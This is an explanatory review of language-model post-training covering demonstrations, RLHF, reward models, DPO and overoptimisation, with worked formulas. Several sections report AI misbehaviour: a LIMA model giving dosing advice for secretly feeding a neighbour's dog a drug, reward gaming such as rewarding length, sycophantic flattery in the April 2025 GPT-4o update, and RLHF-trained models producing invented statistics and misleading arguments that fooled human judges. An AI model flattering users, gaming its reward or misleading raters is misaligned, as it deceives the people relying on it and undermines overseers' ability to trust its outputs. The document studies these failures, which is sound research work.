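Lin and colleagues looked for direct evidence in the models' token choices. They had the fine-tuned version of Llama-2-7B answer 1,000 requests, always taking its most likely token, and checked how the base model ranked each token. The base model ranked the chosen token first 77.7% of the time and in the top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens on which the models disagreed mostly affected style or expressed caution, such as "However", "Thank" and "Remember". Factual words, such as the name of a dog breed, were usually the base model's first choice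 too.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because, at every position, the base model was given everything the fine-tuned model had written so far. The test therefore shows that a base model can continue a good answer, but not that it would have started one. A small share of tokens can also have a large effect. In Zhang and colleagues' maths experiment, about 4% of the tokens accounted for most of the difference.

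*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) is the most thorough test of the hypothesis. All three researchers did the work at Scale AI, which sells training data and so benefits if more examples help. They fine-tuned base models on up to 10,000 examples per task and measured accuracy instead of preference. Accuracy kept rising with the number of examples, roughly as a power law. On school maths and two-step questions, formatting mistakes had mostly levelled off after 100 examples, but reasoning mistakes kept falling.

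They also fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on either LIMA's 1,000 examples or 1,000 worked maths solutions. The first model solved 14.7% of a set of school maths problems and the second solved 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared their answers using LIMA's judging instructions, it preferred the first model's 84.4% of the time and the second's only 0.24%. This also casts doubt on LIMA's finding that up to 16 times as many examples brought no improvement, because Zhou and colleagues measured improvement by ChatGPT's ratings of helpfulness, which could have missed a gain in accuracy.

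Raghavendra and colleagues refute the practical conclusion that a few general examples are enough for every task. But as with reinforcement learning, higher accuracy does not prove that the model gained a new ability, because the worked solutions may only have made it use reasoning it already had.

Their test with new facts is similarly ambiguous. They collected 100 news events from after the base model's training data ended and wrote two-step questions, such as naming the father of the singer with the most-streamed song of 2023. With the relevant event in the prompt, the base model answered 34% correctly, a version fine-tuned on LIMA's examples 48%, and one fine-tuned on older two-step questions 71%. General assistant format therefore explains some of the improvement but not most of it. However, the best model had also practised the test's exact layout of recalling the event, splitting the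 question and then answering.

Researchers have since tended to accept the hypothesis for style and question it for reasoning. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) says that much of what post-training changes is a narrow band of stylistic tokens, but argues that reasoning may go deeper. Wang and colleagues' experiment with "Okay" suggests the opposite, at least for one model. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a teaching text, still cites LIMA as a reason to prefer a few good examples to many poor ones. That advice works for teaching a model to behave like an assistant, but maths and programming require examples of the task itself, often many of them.

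A few examples also fall short on safety. LIMA's training set included 13 refusals or partial refusals. The model responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive requests, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. When a user wanted to slip something into a neighbour's dog's food without permission, the model recommended an antihistamine and gave guidelines for the dose.

### When demonstrations vary in quality

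The loss does not measure how good a demonstration is. If 70% of the answers to a certain kind of request are careful and 30% are careless, the model minimizes its loss by producing both kinds in those proportions. More data with the same mixture will not change that. Zhou and colleagues measured the effect of filtering by training a smaller model on 2,000 Stack Exchange answers, either filtered for quality and style or unfiltered. The model trained on the filtered answers scored half a point higher on a six-point scale.

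With many annotators, a developer could instead try to learn whom to trust. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, did this for a simpler task, in which annotators choose a label from a fixed list instead of writing an answer. Their method gives each annotator a reliability β between 0 and 1 and assumes that

P(label) = β × P_model(label) + (1 − β) / K

where K is the number of possible labels. An annotator with β = 1 always labels as a perfectly trained model would, and one with β = 0 guesses at random. Training adjusts the model and every β together, without an answer key. Annotators whose labels fit the pattern that the model is learning end up with a high β.

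Suppose there are four labels and an annotator chooses one to which the model gives a probability of only 1%. If β is 0.9, the formula gives that label a probability of 3.4%. Because this is low, training pushes the model strongly towards the annotator's choice. If β is 0.1, the probability is 22.6%, because the formula attributes the label mostly to random guessing, and the push is about 60 times weaker.

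Ghiasvand and colleagues tested this on Wikipedia comments that crowd workers had labelled as personal attacks or not. They kept only the 150 workers who agreed most with the reference labels and the 150 who agreed least. With one label per comment, ordinary fine-tuning reached 84.7% accuracy and REALM 92.4%, compared with 96.3% for training on the reference labels. On a related task with several labels per comment, training on the majority vote reached 66.6%, training on every label 70.8%, and REALM 73.1%. Leaving out the average workers made these differences larger than they would be in an ordinary workforce. On a fourth dataset, whose trained raters were all about equally good, REALM made no difference.

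Their simulations show that a model can tolerate many scattered errors but learns the errors that annotators share. They created three annotators, one right 90% of the time and two right 10% of the time, so only 37% of the labels were correct. On questions with four options, ordinary fine-tuning still reached 61.4% accuracy, not far below the 71.6% from perfect labels, because the mistakes were spread over three wrong options and the right answer remained the most common label. On questions with two options, all the mistakes fell on the same wrong answer, and accuracy dropped to 26.3%, well below chance. REALM raised it to 76.5%.

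Nobody has shown that this works for the written answers that chat products depend on. The largest model in the study had 780 million parameters, which is very small by current standards. The formula also needs a fixed list of labels that a careless annotator might pick from at random, and no such list exists for essays or advice. OpenAI controlled quality before the work began by having candidates answer a small set of sensitive requests, rating each answer from 1 to 7, and looking for an average of about 6.

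## Comparisons between outputs and the training built on them

A demonstration gives the model one answer to copy, but it doesn't identify any other answer as worse. Raters provide that information when they choose between outputs. RLHF first uses their choices to train a reward model, then uses that model's scores to guide further training of the main model.

### Why judging is easier than writing

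In *Lecture 8*, Lambert asks whether it is easier to write a good answer or to choose between two. The example is a pair of short poems about an optimistic goldfish, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o wrote in response to the same request. Most people could choose the poem they like better within a minute, but far fewer could write a better one.

Demonstrations also limit how well a model can write, because a model that imitated them perfectly would write only as well as the trainers. A rater, however, can recognise an answer that is better than anything they could have written. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, add that qualities such as politeness, tone and creativity are hard to capture in a single "correct" response.

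Each comparison, however, conveys very little. Liu, Shi and Sun give an example from PRISM, a public collection, in which someone asked who the South African president was. One model answered only "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, noted that political positions change and advised checking recent sources. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer, but the record does not show whether the reason was the name, the full sentences or the caution. A reward model can separate these possible reasons only if it is trained on many other comparisons, such as ones in which the shorter answer is the correct one.

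Lambert points out in *Preference Data* that even when every output in a comparison is wrong, a model can still learn if the rater correctly picks the least bad one.

### What the rater sees

OpenAI's contractors used two screens for each request. On the first, they rated one output at a time, giving it an overall score from 1 to 7 and answering yes-or-no questions, such as whether it failed to follow the instruction, gave harmful advice or expressed a moral judgement. On the second, they ranked all the outputs from best to worst. Ouyang and colleagues published an example in which the outputs were five summaries of research on parrots.

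The score from 1 to 7 is a rating, and the order is a ranking. According to Lambert, developers usually train on rankings and keep ratings as extra information. Ratings depend on a shared standard, and one person's 5 may be another's 6. A strict rater and a lenient one can still rank the outputs in the same order. A developer with only ratings can turn them into comparisons by pairing the highest-rated output with a randomly chosen lower-rated one.

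When raters compare only two outputs, A and B, they often mark their choice on a scale. A 5-point scale runs from "A is much better" through "A is better", "tie" and "B is better" to "B is much better". In its early work, Anthropic used an 8-point scale, which has no midpoint and so makes the rater choose a side. Lambert notes that the training used only which output the rater preferred, so a mark of 1, for a very strong preference for A, counted the same as a mark of 4, for a very slight one.

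Neither scale solves the problem of comparing two outputs that are about equally good. OpenAI encouraged raters to mark such pairs as ties and then left the ties out of the reward model's training, so the raters' work on those pairs went unused. A forced choice keeps the pair in the training data, but the choice may be little better than random.

In Anthropic's interface, the rater talked with the model and chose between two replies. When raters choose at every turn, the conversation normally continues from the reply they preferred. Researchers have not settled whether the person who wrote a request should also judge the answers, since that person may favour an answer that agrees with them.

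Some products collect comparisons from their users. ChatGPT has shown people two replies and asked which they prefer. The image generator Midjourney offers several pictures for each prompt, and its developer uses people's selections in training, so users also act as raters when they pick the best picture for their own use.

### Which outputs to compare

Developers try to collect comparisons of outputs from the model they are about to train, or from a closely related one, because a reward model is most reliable on the kinds of output that raters have judged. Researchers call such comparisons on-policy data. If raters instead compared fluent answers with garbled ones from a weaker model, the reward model would learn to give garbled text a low score, which doesn't help train a model that never produces any. It would learn little about which of two fluent answers is correct.

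Training also makes old comparisons less useful, because the improved model no longer makes the mistakes that raters marked down. Developers therefore collect new comparisons as the model changes. Meta did so in 14 stages for Llama 2, its 2023 model. Most of OpenAI's comparisons for InstructGPT covered outputs from models trained only on demonstrations, but some covered outputs from models already trained with RLHF. Lambert cites research that found on-policy data particularly important, but acknowledges that the need for it "is not well documented".

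### From comparisons to scores

A reward model is usually a language model with a different last layer. In place of a probability for every possible next token, the new layer produces one number, r, for a whole output. To connect these numbers with raters' choices, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons published in 1952:

P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

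The sigmoid function, σ, turns any number into a probability. If A and B have the same score, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being the rater's choice. If A's score is higher by 1, A's chance is 73%. A gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

The training penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the rater's actual choice:

L = − log σ(r_preferred − r_other)

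Suppose output A scores 1 point higher than output B. The penalty is 0.31 if the rater preferred A and 1.31 if the rater preferred B. Training then widens the gap if the rater preferred A and narrows it if the rater preferred B, in proportion to how unexpected the choice was (0.27 for A and 0.73 for B). If 73 of 100 raters prefer A, the 73 small increases and 27 larger decreases cancel out, so the gap stays at 1.

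The gap thus reflects how consistently raters choose one output, which can differ from how much better it is. If 95% of raters prefer an answer because it avoids a spelling mistake, the gap is about 3. If only 60% prefer the safer of two answers because the rest don't notice that the other recommends a dangerous dose of a drug, the gap is about 0.4.

Scores have meaning only relative to each other, because adding 10 to all of them would leave every probability unchanged. OpenAI shifted them so that its contractors' demonstrations had an average score of zero. The formula also assumes that the raters' choices reflect a single ranking. If raters prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, the formula implies that they prefer A to C 88% of the time. No set of scores can fit raters who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Where raters disagree with each other, the reward model learns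 a kind of average of their preferences.

For InstructGPT, contractors ranked between four and nine outputs for each of 33,207 training requests. Each ranking contained 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons, so the total was between roughly 200,000 and 1.2 million before OpenAI removed the ties. These comparisons overlapped heavily. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled them into one collection, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, fitting the particular examples at the expense of new ones. They solved this by processing all the comparisons for a request together, which also reduced computation because the reward model had to evaluate each output only once.

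Ouyang and colleagues tested whether the scores applied beyond the people who supplied the data. They split their raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted 72.4% of choices by raters in those four groups and 69.6% of choices by raters in the group left out. Two raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so the models predicted a rater's choice nearly as well as another rater would have.

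### Training on the scores

Once there is a reward model, the next stage needs no human judgements. The software draws a request, the main model generates an answer, and the reward model scores it. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then raises the probability of answers that scored better than expected and lowers that of the others. Another model predicts the expected score, and PPO limits how much a single update can change the main model. OpenAI used 31,144 customer requests and 256,000 generated answers, so each request came up about eight times.

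The aim is a high average score without moving too far from the starting model, which is normally the one trained on demonstrations. Lambert, in *Training Overview*, gives the standard objective, which in slightly simpler notation is

maximise: average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_start)

Here x is a request, y is an answer, π is the model in training and π_start is the starting model. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. It is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_start(y|x)) over answers from the model in training. An answer that is now ten times as likely as before contributes log 10, or about 2.3, and the divergence is zero if the probabilities have not changed. β sets the penalty for each unit of divergence. Without this penalty, the model could drift towards answers unlike any that raters had judged, for which a high score may not indicate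 quality.

This objective has an exact solution, which Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, derives step by step. Multiply the starting probability of every answer by exp(r/β), then divide by the total so that the probabilities again sum to one:

q(y|x) = π_start(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is that total. Some algebra turns the objective into

−β × KL(π ‖ q) + β log Z(x)

Z(x) does not depend on the model. A divergence is never negative and is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical, so the best possible model is q itself.

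### A worked example

Suppose a request has two possible answers. The starting model gives the good one a probability of 0.1 and the bad one 0.9. The good answer has a score of 2 and the bad one a score of 0, so raters would prefer the good one 88% of the time. With β = 0.5, the formula multiplies the good answer's probability by exp(2/0.5) = e⁴, or about 54.6, and the bad answer's by 1. The results are 5.46 and 0.9, so the good answer's new probability is 5.46/6.36, or about 0.86.

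The table shows why the solution stops there instead of going to 100%.

| Model | Chance of good answer | Average score | Penalty | Score minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10% | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Solution | 86% | 1.72 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Always gives the good answer | 100% | 2.00 | 1.15 | 0.85 |

Removing the last 14% of bad answers would raise the average score by 0.28 but the penalty by 0.36. A higher β makes the model more conservative. The good answer would reach 45% with β = 1 and only 23% with β = 2. OpenAI set β to 0.02, low enough that a score advantage of 0.1 would multiply an answer's odds by 148. But the formula gives the result of unlimited training, and OpenAI stopped after a fixed number of answers.

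An answer that starts with a probability of zero stays there, because multiplying zero by anything gives zero. If the good answer had started at one in a million, the same calculation would raise it only to about one in 18,000. In practice it might not rise at all, because the reward model can score only the answers that the model generates, and 256,000 attempts would probably not include it. This is one reason to train on demonstrations first, so that the model generates good answers often enough for the reward model to score them.

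A language model uses the same parameters to answer every request, so training on one request can change its answers to others. More than 96% of InstructGPT's training data was in English, but the model also learned to follow instructions in other languages. It sometimes answered those instructions in English.

The power distribution that Karan and Du sampled from has the same form. Its "score" is the logarithm of the base model's probability for an answer, and their setting corresponds to a β of one third. RLHF replaces that score with one learned from people, so it can favour an answer that has a low probability under the base model.

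### Training without a reward model

The formula also works in reverse. If the solution reveals how much each probability should change for a given score, then the change in probability reveals the score. Rafailov and colleagues built a simpler method on this idea in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), usually shortened to DPO. Rearranging the formula gives r = β log(π / π_start) + β log Z. The term with Z is the same for every answer to a request, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from another. In the worked example, the good answer rose from 0.1 to 0.86 and the bad one fell from 0.9 to 0.14. The logarithms of those two ratios differ by 4, and multiplying by β = 0.5 gives back the original gap of 2. DPO puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry penalty in place of the reward model's scores:

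L = − log σ( β log[π(y_preferred) / π_start(y_preferred)] − β log[π(y_other) / π_start(y_other)] )

The developer can then train the main model directly on the raters' choices, much as with demonstrations. This method needs no separate reward model, and the main model generates no new answers during training. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes it as much simpler to implement and more stable to train.

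Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO matched or outperformed PPO-based methods with "virtually no tuning" of its settings. But Lambert recalls that the paper came out in May 2023 and others took until around that autumn to find the right data and settings. Until then, developers had trained most openly released assistants on demonstrations alone, because few groups could get the full RLHF procedure running.

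One weakness of DPO is that its penalty depends only on the difference between the two answers, so the penalty can fall even when the model becomes less likely to give the answer the rater preferred. This happens, for example, if the preferred answer's probability falls from 0.10 to 0.08 while the other's falls from 0.20 to 0.04. The lost 0.18 of probability goes to answers that nobody compared. Lambert shows a training run of a small Olmo model in which the preferred answers did become less likely. PPO has some protection against this because it keeps generating and scoring new answers as the model changes.

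### What InstructGPT showed

OpenAI had already used RLHF to improve summaries. With InstructGPT, it tested RLHF on the much wider range of requests that customers submit, and later work followed this approach. Raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, but that figure combines the effects of demonstrations and comparisons. They preferred InstructGPT to the model trained on demonstrations alone 73.4% of the time, which is a better measure of what comparisons add.

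Even that gain may come partly from training on more realistic requests rather than from the comparisons. OpenAI used tens of thousands of customer requests to train the reward model and run PPO, but contractors had written most of the requests in the demonstrations.

The training mattered more than the size of the model. Raters preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The improvement also did not depend on the tastes of the roughly 40 contractors who supplied the training data. Ouyang and colleagues hired a separate group of raters from the same vendors, without a screening test, and this group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate.

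Truthfulness improved less clearly. Besides making up fewer facts when it worked from a supplied text, InstructGPT did better than GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Ouyang and colleagues say in their introduction that it gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, but in their results they call the improvement "small but significant". The smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse on these questions than a GPT-3 model of the same size. InstructGPT was no less biased than GPT-3 on two tests of social stereotypes, and when a prompt asked for abuse, its output was much more toxic than GPT-3's.

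Some of the remaining faults probably came from the comparisons. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, GPT-3's answer was that the cannonball would bounce off because a pumpkin is a strong magnet. InstructGPT's answer began with the claim that no one could accurately predict the result, then listed the cannonball's size, weight and density among the relevant factors. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that InstructGPT hedges like this because they told raters to reward humility about uncertain matters, and the reward model learned to score hedging highly.

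RLHF also lowered the model's scores on public tests of reading comprehension, everyday reasoning and translation from French, a loss that researchers call an alignment tax. Ouyang and colleagues reduced this loss by also training the model to predict pretraining text during PPO, with eight pieces of text for each answer it generated. This lifted the model above GPT-3 on the everyday reasoning test, but it remained behind on translation and two reading tests. Raters liked its outputs about as much as before. Raising β worked less well, because it lowered the reward substantially and never fully restored the scores on the two reading tests.

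Training the largest InstructGPT model with RLHF took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, only 1.6% of what OpenAI had used to pretrain GPT-3. This small amount of extra training helped OpenAI's customers more than a hundredfold increase in model size.

### How later models use comparisons

Later developers kept using the comparisons, but in different ways. The table draws on Lambert and Timbers's *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (2026) and Lambert's textbook.

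| Model | Use of comparisons |
|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | One reward model scores answers during PPO |
| Llama 2 (2023) | Separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, over several rounds of RLHF |
| Llama 3 (2024) | A reward model selects answers to imitate, then DPO, over six rounds |
| Tülu 3 (2024) | DPO on about a million comparisons, then verifiable rewards |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | Reward models for general requests in the last stage, after large-scale training on verifiable rewards |

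Llama 3 is evidence that a strong assistant does not need PPO. In each round, Meta had the current model generate several answers per request and used the reward model to keep the best. Meta then trained on those answers as if they were demonstrations and finished with DPO. This extends best-of-N by teaching the model to produce the selected answers itself, so it does not have to generate extra answers and discard them when people use it.

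The Allen Institute for AI published the full training procedure for its Tülu 3 model, which makes it possible to see where comparisons help most. According to Lambert, who led the project, the comparison stage made the model much better at chat and also improved other skills. A final stage then used verifiable rewards on only about 10,000 requests to improve maths and similar abilities. DeepSeek trained its R1 model mainly with verifiable rewards and used learned preferences mostly for requests that have no checkable answer.

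In 2026 several developers switched to training specialist models for areas such as maths, programming and the use of software tools, then combining them into one. The final model generates its own answers, and training moves the probability it gives each token towards that of the relevant specialist. Xiaomi introduced this method with MiMo-V2-Flash in January. DeepSeek-V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra each use more than ten specialists, and Kimi K3 uses nine. Lambert and Timbers say one reason for the change is that training on maths, programming and longer tasks in a single run eventually improves one skill at the expense of another.

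The 2022 form of RLHF is now one of several components of training, and outsiders cannot measure how much it still depends on human judgements. Lambert reports that, as of 2026, no developer has released an open model with all its human comparisons and the methods used to collect them. Many new projects use judgements from other AI models instead, and the mix of human and AI judgements used to train the leading models is not public.

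## What goes wrong when a model is trained to please raters

A reward model approximates raters' preferences, which in turn approximate what the developer wants, such as a correct answer or a good story. If the reward model predicts those preferences wrongly, the main model can earn high scores with outputs that raters would reject. If the raters themselves prefer the wrong things, even a reward model that predicts their preferences perfectly will reward those things.

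### How quality can fall while the score rises

A reward model's score is a proxy, meaning that it stands in for another measure. According to an adage known as Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes several ways this can happen to a reward model's score.

The simplest involves random error. Suppose that the score is an output's true quality plus an error, and that the two vary equally. Anyone who selects high-scoring outputs then selects partly for quality and partly for lucky errors, so each extra point of score brings only half a point of quality. More generally, for normally distributed quality and errors,

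gain in quality = gain in score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

The fraction is never negative, so this kind of error makes training less effective but not harmful. For quality to fall, the relation between score and quality must change as the outputs change. Suppose the longer answers in the raters' comparisons were nearly always better because they contained more information. The reward model may learn to reward length itself. Training then produces answers longer than any the raters saw, and their scores keep rising after the extra length has started to make them worse. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI had seen trained models give very long answers where a short one would have been better.

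### An experiment with a simulated rater

Tracking true quality throughout training would take a huge number of human judgements. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the raters with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model, and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimised language models against each proxy, by best-of-N or by RL, and scored the results with the gold model.

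The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, levelled off and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gain in gold score, R, followed these formulas:

best-of-N: R = d(a − b·d)

RL: R = d(a − b·log d)

Here a reflects the initial benefit of optimisation, and b reflects how quickly the proxy's faults reduce that benefit. Gao and colleagues chose the formulas by trial and error. However, they settled on the best-of-N formula using results for up to 1,000 outputs, and it correctly predicted the results for 60,000.

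With best-of-N, the gain peaks at a²/(4b), when d = a/(2b). If a = 1 and b = 0.2, for example, the gain peaks at 1.25, with about 1,400 outputs per request. With 60,000 outputs, the gain falls to 1.16, even though the chosen output has a higher proxy score.

Larger reward models had a lower b, and so a higher peak. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, the reward models did little better than chance. Training four times on the same comparisons did not help, whereas using four times as many new ones helped substantially. The size of the main model had little effect on when the decline began.

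The usual protection is the penalty for moving away from the starting model. In these experiments, the gold score at any given divergence was no better with the penalty than without it, so the penalty did no more than stopping training early would. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. Another remedy is to collect comparisons of the model's new outputs and train a new reward model on them. If a and b stay the same in every round, their formula predicts that splitting RL into k rounds adds b·d·log k to the final gold score. They left this prediction for others to test.

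### How far more comparisons help

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the experiment with newer models and up to 300,000 comparisons. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies 0.6 to 4 billion. They also proved a limit on the gain in a simplified model of the problem:

gain ≤ σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

σ measures how much the quality of possible answers varies, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given request. Because only the smaller of the two terms counts, a developer with few comparisons gains nothing from a large K and risks over-optimisation. K should therefore grow with the logarithm of M.

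The formula implies steeply diminishing returns. With p = 1, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the limit by only 38%. In the experiments, the peak gain closely followed the square root of log M, which explained 99.2% of the variation for the smallest proxy, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. Log M without the square root explained 99.0%, so the evidence is stronger for diminishing returns than for this exact curve. The pattern held even when random errors reversed about a third of the judgements.

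In both studies a model played the part of the rater. Neither study could therefore measure the harm from tastes that human raters share.

### Telling people what they want to hear

Raters tend to favor answers that agree with them. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, long or sycophantic.

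Even a slight preference among raters can have a large effect on the model. Suppose a user states a mistaken opinion, and the model can agree with it or correct it. If 55% of raters prefer the answer that agrees, the Bradley–Terry formula scores that answer 0.2 higher than the correction. With β = 0.1, training that reaches the exact solution multiplies the odds of agreement by about 7.4. A model that used to agree 10% of the time would then agree 45% of the time. With β = 0.02, the value OpenAI used for InstructGPT, it would almost always agree.

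A developer can tell raters to reward corrections, as OpenAI did in its instructions for evaluating InstructGPT. That is harder to do with feedback from a product's users.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April.

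The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, more recent data, and an added reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI wrote that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that together they had weakened its primary reward signal (quoted in Willison, 2025). OpenAI said that signal "had been holding sycophancy in check" (quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*).

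Adding a useful signal could do this if the signal is given too much weight. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the thumbs data score the flattering answer 1.5 points above the honest one. If the thumbs data have half the weight of the primary signal, the honest answer still leads by 0.25 points. If they have equal weight, the flattering answer leads by 0.5 points, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

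OpenAI's automatic tests before the release missed the problem, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. OpenAI also ran A/B tests, which give some users the new version and compare their reactions with everyone else's. The results were unsurprisingly positive, since people who give a flattering reply a thumbs-up probably also like a flattering model.

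Some people who tried the model before launch noticed that it seemed slightly "off". OpenAI had asked them to focus on tone and style and had not told them to look for sycophancy. The company gave more weight to the A/B tests and released the update.

Besides restoring an earlier version, OpenAI changed how it planned to use feedback. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term reactions. It said it was revising its methods to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction, and it promised people more control over how ChatGPT behaves. Giving weight to long-term satisfaction will reduce flattery only if users grow tired of being flattered.

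### Wrong answers that look right

Raters may also approve a wrong answer because they miss the mistake. Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes this more common, using two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a version of Llama 2 chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the programming task, a DeepSeek model wrote code for a difficult problem. Both models had 7 billion parameters.

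They trained the reading model in two ways, one using a reward model built from human judgements of similar arguments and the other using a reward model built from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. For programming, they first watched how people check code. People wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests available.

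Thirty-five people then had three minutes to judge each reading answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more for correct judgements and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, in percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
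| Judgements that were wrong, before and after RLHF | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that people accepted, before and after RLHF | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The outputs became barely more correct. With the task-specific reward, people did worse than a coin toss.

RLHF changed what the model's mistakes looked like. Before RLHF, its arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves, but afterward they were consistent, and some contained invented statistics or carefully selected quotations. Its programs became harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests, and wrong programs could pass all of them. The students spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF, so they had not become careless.

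Others have since found serious flaws in the reading experiments. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the code cut each story to about 480 tokens during training. In 86% to 88% of cases, the remaining text was not enough to answer the question. The reward models received none of the story. The main model therefore had little chance to learn the right answers, and the reward models could score an argument only on whether it sounded good.

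Chandna and colleagues repeated the Chatbot Arena version with full stories and a newer model, Llama 3.1. This time RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the stories again, the new model did little better than chance. Wen and colleagues told them that limiting the information was deliberate, because real raters have limited information too.

This weakens the reading results but does not settle the question, because Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human judgements. The programming experiment had a milder version of the same flaw: about 30% of the problem descriptions were cut short. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. They doubt only that the experiment shows how strong that incentive is in ordinary RLHF.

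The two sets of results are consistent if RLHF favours persuasion mainly when the facts are unavailable. Wen and colleagues found evidence for this when they rewarded the model for being correct. It became more accurate, and its remaining errors misled people far less. A developer should therefore make sure that the main model, the reward model and the raters all have the material they need to check an answer. Detecting the problem afterwards is harder. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. It had been almost perfect at spotting bad code from a model deliberately trained to write it, but here it was not much better than guessing.

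### Why outputs become alike

Raters also tend to like familiar text. This matters most for jokes, stories and other requests with many good answers, where raters may pick the more familiar of two equally good outputs. A model trained on those choices keeps producing the same few answers, which researchers call mode collapse.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call the raters' preference typicality bias. Leaving out random noise, they write the reward as

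r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_start(y|x)

Here r_true is the output's actual usefulness, and α is the strength of the bias. The second term is higher for text to which the starting model assigns a higher probability.

The estimate of α comes from 6,874 pairs of answers in HelpSteer, a public collection of human ratings. Both answers in each pair had the same correctness rating, but people still tended to rate the more likely text as more helpful. α was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which base model supplied the probabilities. Since the answers matched only on correctness, part of this preference may be for clearer writing rather than familiarity.

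RLHF then amplifies the bias. Its exact solution multiplies each starting probability by exp(r/β), and exp(α log π_start / β) is the same as π_start^(α/β). The result is

π(y|x) ∝ π_start(y|x)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(x, y)/β)

Suppose five jokes are equally good and have starting probabilities of 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10%. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, training raises each probability to the sixth power and rescales the results to total 100%. The most likely joke goes from 30% to 69%, and the least likely from 10% to 0.1%. Karan and Du used the same kind of sharpening to improve answers to maths problems, where a likely answer is often the right one. With jokes, sharpening only makes the model repetitive. A more accurate reward model would not help, because it would also reproduce the raters' bias more accurately.

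Disagreement between raters can have a similar effect. Suppose 80% of people prefer one answer to a political question, 20% prefer another, and the model starts with no preference. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) calculated in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* that with β = 0.1, the trained model gives the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time, because training raises the 4-to-1 odds to the tenth power.

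Their remedy gives separate weights to the KL penalty's two effects, which are keeping outputs likely under the starting model and rewarding variety. With a high enough weight on variety, the model would in theory reproduce the 80–20 split. In practice, a weight between that and the usual one worked best, partly because some disagreement in the data is noise.

### What a loss of variety costs

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared Llama 3.1 base models with post-trained versions. When they asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, Meta's post-trained version answered 7 most of the time. The base model also chose 7 more often than any other number, but its choices were far more evenly spread.

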